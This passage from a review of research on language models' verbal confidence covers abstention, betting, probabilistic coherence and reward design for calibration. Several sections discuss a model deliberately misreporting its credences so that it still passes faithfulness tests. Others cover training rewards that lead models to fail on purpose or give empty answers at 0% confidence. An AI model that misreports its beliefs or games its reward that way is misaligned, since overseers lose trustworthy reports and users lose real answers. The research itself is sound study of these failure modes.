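Kumaran and colleagues also intervened in Gemma's internal activity, as Herrmann and Levinstein recommend. They averaged the activity over 25 questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer, and subtracted the average over 25 where it only slightly favoured one. Then they added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without intervention, 66.5% when pushed at full strength towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed at full strength towards high confidence.

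This shows that the pattern affects abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of Gemma's best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The pattern could therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, whatever the reason.

They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned a given level of confidence into a decision. But Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every answer. A shift of probability between those options is therefore nearly the same as a change in whether Gemma abstains, and we would expect it to account for most of the effect. A sceptic could reasonably ask for a pattern taken from questions with no option to abstain, and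 for evidence that the stated confidence changes with the choices.

#### When the prompt sets the bar

In a final experiment, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold T, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but not at the right points. The researchers' fitted rule puts the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain at roughly:

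T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction exactly, T would equal its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, the rule instead gives a T of about 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time even when the prompt required only about 46% confidence. The prompt may have made abstaining unusually attractive by describing it as asking an all-knowing system for advice.

The other models departed from the instruction in different ways. Each extra point of confidence offset a 1.49-point rise in the threshold for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also dropped a Llama model from the study because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The connection between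 confidence and abstention therefore appears in models and prompts that produce a reasonable number of abstentions, and some do not.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that when wrong answers carried a penalty, models mostly failed to use their stated confidence well in deciding when to abstain, even though that confidence was informative. They kept answering when penalties were high and lost far more points than they would have by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was low.

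These findings can both be true. A model might abstain whenever its stated confidence is below 0.3, regardless of the penalty, so that confidence perfectly predicts when it abstains. But if a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, the model should abstain below 0.9, and each answer it gives at 0.6 loses 3 points on average. A developer could fix this without changing the model by having a separate program withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the right threshold.

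### Defending an answer

Confidence should also affect what a model does when a user objects. Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models questions, challenged their answers with replies such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether the models kept their answers. A model scores +1 if it always keeps more confident answers more often than less confident ones, and −1 if it does the reverse, so a model that often changes its answers can still score well.

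GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.56. In each pair, the stronger model was less consistent. On GPQA's science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.17, which means it tended to give up its more confident answers.

In this experiment, the researchers measured confidence from token probabilities or agreement among samples, not from stated numbers, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. On SimpleQA, the Llama model scored 0.64 when they used agreement and −0.89 when they used token probabilities. The model's behaviour was the same both times, so at least one of the measures badly misrepresents its confidence. Requiring models to state their confidence made most of them more consistent.

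### Accepting or declining a task

In a test closer to a real bet, Barkan and colleagues showed a model a programming task and asked it to state the probability that it would succeed. The model then accepted or declined a contract that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each run had nine contracts in sequence, and the model could see the results of its earlier ones. The researchers chose tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it would succeed at would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

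Every model overestimated its chances, and went on predicting success more than half the time after repeatedly failing. Barkan and colleagues estimated from each model's decisions how it valued gains and losses, and found that the decisions were still approximately rational given those values and the model's stated probabilities. The models lost money because those probabilities were too high. This suggests that a developer would need to correct the probabilities but not the decision-making, whereas models that ignore their stated probabilities would need a different remedy.

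Experience changed some models' choices more than their stated probabilities. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, the ideal rate, and its profits had risen, but its stated probabilities had fallen only somewhat. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. A model that gives itself a 70% chance of success and declines the contract turns down an expected gain of 40 cents, which makes sense only if it weighs a $1 loss more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as a $1 gain.

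Another possibility is that failure lowered the credence behind the choices more than it lowered the stated probability. Varying the stakes wouldn't show whether this happened. Suppose one model weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains, and another weighs them equally but acts on its stated odds divided by 2.5. The two will accept exactly the same contracts on success, whatever the payoffs. An evaluator could distinguish them by offering bets on failure. At a stated probability of 70%, the first model would refuse an even bet on either success or failure. The second acts on a credence of about 48% and would bet on its own failure, though a model that stands to win by failing also has a reason to fail.

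Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chances of success after each step of long software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. An agent that uses such estimates to decide whether to continue a task may therefore persist too long.

### Training models to act on their numbers

Developers may be able to teach models to act on their stated probabilities. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026) with six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. Their 200 cases came from 20 datasets on real-world events, such as whether a student drops out. They first asked each model for the probability of the event. In a new conversation, they added the penalty for each mistake and asked for a probability and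 a decision together.

If supporting a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100 and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers used five pairs of costs and described each choice in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase, a trade and a bet.

When the models replied without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Mentioning the costs also changed the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond what random variation would explain, although the evidence about the student was the same. Both problems make it harder for an evaluator to predict a model's choice from its stated probability, because the model may use a different probability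 when it chooses, and its choice may contradict that probability too.

Three of the six models made far fewer mistakes when the prompt told them to work through the problem in writing, with only 5% to 8% of their decisions then contradicting their probabilities. For these models, much of the mismatch seems to have come from skipping the calculation, which is a less serious fault than lacking a stable estimate.

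The training treated each model's own original probability as correct and taught the model to choose the action that followed from it. The training didn't include the events' outcomes, so it could make the model more consistent without making its probabilities more accurate. For the three models that had already done well with written reasoning, training on worked calculations reduced contradictions to below 2% on the kinds of description used in training.

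The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing a choice. When the researchers left a class of descriptions, such as bets and trades, out of training, models trained to reply directly still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time on that class. Three of the models trained on worked calculations did worse on the omitted classes than they had with written reasoning and no training. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained to follow its probabilities when buying insurance will also follow them when placing a bet.

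The researchers also removed one or both costs from some prompts and replaced them with an irrelevant detail of the same length. If either cost is missing, even a good probability can't justify a decision. Without training, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases when replying directly. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time.

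### What passing a test shows

Yamin and colleagues proved that if a system passes both of the tests in the diagnosis study, its choices are exactly those of some roughly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the reports than to proving them. A system that deliberately misreports its beliefs could still pass.

A model that always reports half the odds it acts on would pass both tests. If its credence is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, it writes "67%", or odds of 2 to 1. Each written number corresponds to exactly one credence, so the action adds no information, and higher numbers still go with higher credences. An observer who doesn't know what the model values can't distinguish it from an honest model that is slightly more willing to act.

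A failed test also has to be interpreted carefully because, as Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs*, any such test has to assume something about what is reasonable. The diagnosis study assumes that only the action and the patient's condition matter to the model. A model that was especially reluctant to leave elderly patients undiagnosed would break that assumption. If elderly patients given a 30% probability of illness were ill more often than younger patients given the same probability, the model's actions would help predict illness beyond what its stated probabilities do, even if it believed those probabilities.

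Explicit instructions about when to act make some kinds of misreporting easier to detect. Suppose a model halves its odds when it reports them, so that it states 67% when its credence is 80%. If a prompt tells it to act only above 75%, it will visibly break the rule by acting on claims that it rates at 67%. Researchers could also check how often those claims are true, which would be 80% of the time if the model's credences were accurate. But the first check would miss a model that deliberately adjusted its choices to match its false numbers, and the second would also flag a model that was honestly underconfident. To distinguish deliberate misreporting from honest underconfidence, researchers would need evidence from inside the model, or from choices that it made without knowing that anyone would compare them with its numbers.

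## Whether stated probabilities are consistent with one another

Evaluators can also compare a model's stated probabilities with each other, without knowing the right answers or having the model make any choices. Suppose a model gives "the hall of fame is in Idaho" a probability of 80% and, in a separate conversation, gives "the hall of fame isn't in Idaho" 30%. At those odds, an opponent can sell the model a ticket on the first claim for 80 cents and one on the second for 30 cents, each paying $1 if its claim is true. Exactly one ticket wins, so the opponent collects $1.10 and pays out $1.

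A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes someone lose money whatever happens. According to de Finetti's theorem, a finite set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it agrees with the laws of probability, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. It is easy to prove that coherence rules out a Dutch book, because bets priced at coherent probabilities have an expected profit of zero and so can't lose money in every outcome.

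The other direction uses geometry. Each possible outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros marking which claims are true, and every coherent set of probabilities is a weighted average of such lists. If we plot the lists as points, the coherent sets fill a solid shape with flat sides. An incoherent set lies outside the shape, so a plane can separate it from the shape, and the tilt of that plane determines the stakes for a Dutch book.

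### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposed the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty for incoherent models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied it to forecasts of stock returns, so their results concern events in the world and not the models' own answers. They measure the largest profit that an opponent can guarantee per unit staked:

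max over stakes b of [min over outcomes j of Σ b_i(M_ij − p_i)], with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, and b_i is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't depend on which outcome happened, so evaluators can use it on questions that nobody can answer yet.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. An opponent can buy a third of a ticket that pays $1 on each of the narrow ranges, for about 26.1 cents in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, which leaves the opponent a profit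 of about 1.1 cents, or 0.011 per unit staked.

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising the first two by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and no set of smaller changes would. In general, a guaranteed profit of 0.2 means that at least one probability has to change by 0.2 or more.

### Results for 15 models

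Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. The next day's return had to fall into one of four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models judged each event in a separate conversation, as if the questions came from different users. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 replies across 15 models and several variations.

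The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the lower figure is about 40 times the maximum rounding could produce. Brier scores, by contrast, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Most of a Brier score on this task comes from the unpredictability of stock returns. If returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew this would expect to score about 0.205.

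The models' rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models were generally also more accurate. Some models may have seen the period's stock prices in training, which could have improved their accuracy. Coherence also distinguished the models better than accuracy did, since 101 of the 105 pairs differed clearly in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score.

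Coherence and accuracy go together for a mathematical reason. Correcting the three probabilities in the example reduces their total squared error by about 0.0004, whichever range the return falls in. Because this gain is tiny, a model can be noticeably incoherent and lose little accuracy.

GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were less coherent when questions linked several events. When the researchers added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links still had higher profits.

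### Coffee, phone batteries and gut feelings

Andrews and Sarkar then added a short note from the user to the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B. One note read "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and another mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Incoherence increased most when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

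An anchor such as 70% can make a model's probabilities incoherent by pulling those for an event and its opposite towards the same number. Suppose the model would normally give the event 0.16 and its opposite 0.84. If the anchor moves each probability a tenth of the way to 0.70, they become 0.214 and 0.826, which add up to 1.04 instead of 1.

The user's gut feeling might count as evidence, however. A user who says 70% when the question is about a fall, and 70% again when it is about no fall, gives the model different information in the two conversations, so a reasonable forecaster could give probabilities that don't add up to 1. But the phone battery gives no information about the stock, and mentioning it also made the forecasts less coherent. This gives some support to the sceptic who doubts that a model's single replies report a stable credence.

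Relevant information didn't always help either. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its probabilities more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself or adding a news headline about the company made them less coherent. Averaging five replies helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times.

Asking about all 14 events in one conversation reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero, so this approach is useful for anyone who needs a consistent set of forecasts. The result is weaker as evidence of stable credences, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence within one chat as a less demanding test than coherence across independent chats.

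### Older checks and newer models

Before Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence in language models, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) had reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in the same systematic ways as people's. When the models were asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers also varied most for middling probabilities and least for extreme ones, as people's do. Estimating probabilities by imagining a few cases and counting would produce this pattern, and Zhu and Griffiths draw a parallel with a theory that explains human judgment in a similar way.

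*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten logical checks to forecasts of world events. It also measured incoherence by an opponent's guaranteed profit, but against a market maker whose prices let the opponent profit more from errors near 0 and 1. If a model gives an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.89 and 0.01, both totals differ from 1 by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs, while Paleka and colleagues' is about 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

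A check counted as failed if the error was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite. How well coherence predicted accuracy depended on the check. The most informative check was whether the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, equalled the probability of both P and Q. On questions from forecasting sites, failures of this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts. On questions made from news articles, failures to make the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 had a correlation of −0.36 with the Brier score, so the less coherent forecasters were, if anything, more accurate. The study compared only a few forecasters, all now old.

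The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its forecasts to be more consistent. This improved results on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve results on other checks or accuracy. That is compatible with the guaranteed gain from correcting incoherent forecasts, which applies only to the group of related questions as a whole. The gain can be very small, and the forecast for any one question may get worse.

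Recent models can do much better. Potash (2026, *Latent Coherence*) gave seven of them short sets of records, such as the track record of a news source, and asked each model several questions about a claim in separate conversations. Suppose a model thinks the source is careful with probability 0.7, and that the claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it isn't. The model should then give the claim a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of the figure implied by their other answers.

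Many of these questions were simple calculations, and every model was nearly coherent on them. The gaps were largest when the records described probabilities in words and the claim combined several smaller claims. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging its answers would reduce them, but Gemini's tended to persist, and asking again wouldn't remove them.

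Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two ways of getting the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. The gap is still a useful warning for a user who doesn't know the right answer.

### Responding to new evidence

Coherence also applies to how a model changes its mind. Bayes' theorem says that:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

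In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule. The models' updates were nearly Bayesian when evidence was given in some ways. When it was given in other ways, the models seemed to rely on learned rules of thumb, which often did better on the tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so reasoning from it correctly doesn't give the best answer.

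Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and rates a piece of evidence as four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. After seeing the evidence, it should move to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If it moves only to 0.6, it is inconsistent. But if the evidence is actually 1.5 times as likely, 0.6 is the right answer, and the inconsistent model is more accurate than it would have been at 0.8.

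Departing from Bayes' theorem doesn't generally help, though. Pal and colleagues found that older models' probabilities often got worse after the models saw extra information. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that among models with only pretraining, the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with the theorem.

### Confidence in rival answers

The same tests work on a model's confidence in its own answers. If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of the rival answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 factual questions from a Qwen model and asked how confident it was in each. After they grouped answers with the same meaning, the totals differed from 1 by about 5 on average. A total can't be more than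 1 too low, so most must have been far too high. The model was close to certain of nearly everything it wrote, including answers that contradicted each other.

Near-certainty can also hide inconsistency. When a question takes two steps, a model that is told the answer to the first should be at least as confident about the second as about the whole question. The model's stated probabilities mostly passed this test because nearly all were close to 1. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed, the model failed on 31% of questions. Some of those failures could be due to chance, since each measurement used at most 16 samples.

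*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) suggests that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim it is shown. It might give 60% both to the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. The paper notes that this may not be strictly irrational, because the fact that someone mentioned a date could be a reason to believe it.

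Their correction has the model write rival answers, called distractors, and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in all the answers)

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and two rival answers 0.6 and 0.3, the total is 1.5, and dividing 0.6 by that total gives a corrected confidence of 0.4. A second, smaller model reduces the weight of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. The full method, DINCO, averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree. The table shows results where the starting confidence is P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being correct.

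| Method | Qwen3-8B, trivia: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| P(True), corrected | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

The correction improves discrimination as well as calibration, because the totals tend to be higher on questions the model gets wrong. It works less well without access to token probabilities. With GPT-4.1's written numbers instead, DINCO had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of only 0.605, and simple agreement was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

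The model has to rate the rivals separately because, if it saw them together, it could use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 1. That may also be why GPT-OSS-120B was so coherent when it saw all 14 stock events at once. Dividing each rating by the total also makes the numbers consistent by arithmetic, so the consistency of the corrected numbers is limited as evidence about the model's credences.

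### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but the forecaster will be wrong every day. A model that gives "Texas" a probability of 1 and every other state 0 is also coherent about the hall of fame. A less extreme model could say 50% to everything and still pass several of the checks used by Paleka and colleagues, as they note. It would fail if asked about three rival answers. Developers who trained a model only to be coherent might therefore get one that is consistently wrong or uninformative.

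A calibrated system can be slightly incoherent. Suppose a system judges 100 geography claims, 65 of them true, and 100 history claims, 55 of them true. It gives each geography claim a probability of 0.65 and each history claim 0.55, but gives the negation of every claim 0.40. The system is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 negations are true, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.05 in geography and 0.95 in history, when they should add up to 1.

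| Statements | Stated probability | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Geography claims | 0.65 | 65% |
| History claims | 0.55 | 55% |
| Opposites of all 200 claims | 0.40 | 40% |

The system is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 opposites are true (35 in geography and 45 in history). Yet each geography claim and its opposite add up to 1.05, and each history claim and its opposite add up to 0.95, so an opponent could make a sure profit on every pair. The system could still act faithfully on these numbers because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, someone can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent. Users could rely on its probabilities one at a time with little harm, but should correct them before combining many in a long calculation.

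## How to reward a bet on one's own answer

In most of the tests of betting and coherence, a researcher chose the claims. A system that rates its own answer also chooses the claim it bets on. The Brier score gives the system a reason to report its confidence in that claim honestly, but no reason to choose a good claim.

Suppose a model has credences of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 in the four options of a multiple-choice question. It picks the first and reports 60% confidence. Its squared error is 0.16 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. In general, a model that honestly reports a probability p of being right has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), as the earlier formula for the expected Brier score shows.

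If the model instead picks the last option and reports 2%, its expected error is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. If it can write any answer, it can write "Atlantis", report 0% and get a perfect score. The expected error is smallest at 0% and 100%, so the model can score as well with an answer that is certainly wrong as with one that is certainly right.

An entrant could use this trick to top a leaderboard based only on Brier scores, though publishing accuracy as well would expose it. The problem is more serious in training, which pushes a model towards whatever scores best. Economists face the same problem with people. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe someone who doesn't know the answer to a test question but is sure that one option is wrong. If the test also rewards accurate confidence, this person may earn more by choosing that option and reporting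 that it is almost certainly wrong.

### Adding a point for being right

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple remedy, which is to give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error. If the model states s and its chance of being right is p, its expected reward is:

p − [(p − s)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − s)²

Whatever answer the model gives, it earns the highest average score, p², by stating a confidence s equal to the probability p that the answer is right. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, an honest model scores 0.84 if it is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, an average of 0.36. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

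| Answer given | Chance of being right | Stated | Expected squared error (lower is better) | Expected combined reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.60 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| First option, overstated | 0.60 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Second option | 0.30 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Last option | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| "Atlantis" | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The $1 tickets used to measure credences help explain why this works. Suppose the price of a ticket on the model's answer is drawn uniformly between $0 and $1, and the model buys whenever the price is below s. On average it gains s − s²/2 if it is right and loses s²/2 if it is wrong. The combined reward is exactly twice these amounts. The model bets only on its own answer, so it can profit only by being right. The Brier score alone equals the combined reward minus 1 point for every right answer, so a model can improve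 its score by answering wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues prove that, with a proper score, the bonus for being right must be large enough that a right answer never earns less than a wrong answer given with the same honest confidence. For the squared error, the bonus must be at least 1 point. For the logarithmic score, no fixed bonus is enough, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0%.

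The combined reward also does little to reward improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer, p, from 5% to 15% increases the expected reward by only 0.02 (0.0225 − 0.0025), compared with 0.10 under right-or-wrong grading. A developer could give 2 points instead of 1 for a right answer. The expected reward would then be p² + p, and the incentive to report confidence honestly would not change.

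### When a question about confidence is safe to reward

Pęski and Stewart ask when an experimenter can pay people to report a belief about their own choice without changing what they choose. The payment must make reporting the belief they actually hold the only best report, and it must leave the set of best choices unchanged.

This is possible when a test pays a fixed amount for a right answer and the experimenter asks how likely the answer is to be right. The person states a probability r, and a computer draws a number z evenly between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, the person wins a prize if their answer is right. Otherwise, they win the same prize with probability z. Someone with a credence of p should state p, and their chance of winning is then:

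p × p + (1 − p²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2

This rises with p, as the combined reward does, so the person has no reason to choose a worse answer. A squared-error score for confidence doesn't ensure this by itself, even if it pays in chances of winning a prize.

The general condition, called alignment, is that the quantity the question asks about must equal, after any needed rescaling, the payoff from the choice plus something the choice can't affect. Asking people what score they expect always meets this condition, but asking how likely they are to be exactly right often doesn't.

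Partial credit, for example, can cause a conflict. Suppose the task is to guess a number from 1 to 6, with 1 point for the exact number and half a point for being off by one. Someone assigns a probability of 0.4 to 2 and 0.3 each to 5 and 6. Guessing 5 has an expected score of 0.45, and guessing 2 only 0.40. But 2 is more likely to be exactly right, so a reward that rises with the chance of being exactly right encourages the worse guess. Pęski and Stewart prove that in problems like this, any reward for the probability of being exactly right distorts some choices. An evaluator who gives a model partial credit should therefore ask the model for its expected score.

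They also show that an experimenter can't safely reward confidence in reaching a certain total score. In their example, a test includes the same four-choice question four times. Someone whose best guess has a 40% chance of being right would average 1.6 correct answers by giving it every time, but would have a 60% chance of getting none. Choosing a different option each time gets exactly one right, so the person can be certain of scoring above zero. Rewarding a model for its confidence that at least one of several attempts will succeed could likewise encourage it to spread its guesses across different answers.

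An experimenter could avoid the conflict by not mentioning the confidence question until the answer is final. Pęski and Stewart think this is unlikely to work when people answer many questions, because they will come to expect the confidence question. The approach is even less promising for training, which repeats the same format thousands of times.

### Training with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues tested their reward with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning and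 answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other question sets: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| 1 point if right | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0 | not applicable | 0% | 0 |

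The model in the last row had already been trained to answer correctly. When its reward then depended only on the squared error, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This made it perfectly calibrated but useless. The combined reward kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. It also taught the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which ordinary training didn't. In a separate run on mathematics, the combined reward gave an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for ordinary training.

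The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, the model trained on HotpotQA was right 12% of the time. Its ECE was 0.34, much better than the 0.88 after ordinary training, but the model was still badly overconfident. Its confidence in rival answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA and to more than 1 on unfamiliar questions.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. When the researchers asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its doubts, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

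They also tried applying the squared-error reward only to the text after the answer, so that rewarding calibration wouldn't influence the answer itself. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. Restricting the reward this way therefore prevents the model from failing on purpose, but in this experiment the model learned much less about which answers were wrong.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) generalizes the combined reward to allow other proper scores, and *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on it by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

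### When training finds the loophole

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested rewards whose two parts are wrongly balanced. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model earns more by failing on purpose. With 1 point for a right answer and an ordinary logarithmic penalty, deliberate failure earns more when p is below about 0.65.

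The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a similarly modified HotpotQA.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if right | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| 1 point, minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| 1 point, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| 1 point, minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

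With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if it gave up mainly on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which a user might welcome. But a developer who doubled the penalty to improve calibration would in effect have unintentionally set a confidence target of 0.5.

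The theory doesn't predict whether a model will learn to exploit the loophole during training. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, including on its easier problems. Damani and colleagues found that the logarithmic penalty made a model give up completely on a simple guessing game but not on HotpotQA. Rewards without the loophole can also reduce accuracy. One scheme that Tan and colleagues prove safe cut accuracy on the easier problems of the second mathematics set from 53% to 33%.

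### Training on confidence targets

Developers can also train a model to decide whether to answer based on a stated confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the target. The training method in that attempt divided the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. If half the attempts at a question are right and half are wrong, this turns the rewards into +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, so the model gets almost no information about the size of the penalty.

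He and colleagues removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, because very large penalties made training unstable. By the end, a right answer at target t earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, the same as the gain or loss on a ticket that costs t dollars and pays $1 if the answer is right. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target, the combined reward is therefore twice the average of these scores over all targets.

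As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight sets of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy was still well short of 90% at the highest setting.

### What the size of a stake shows

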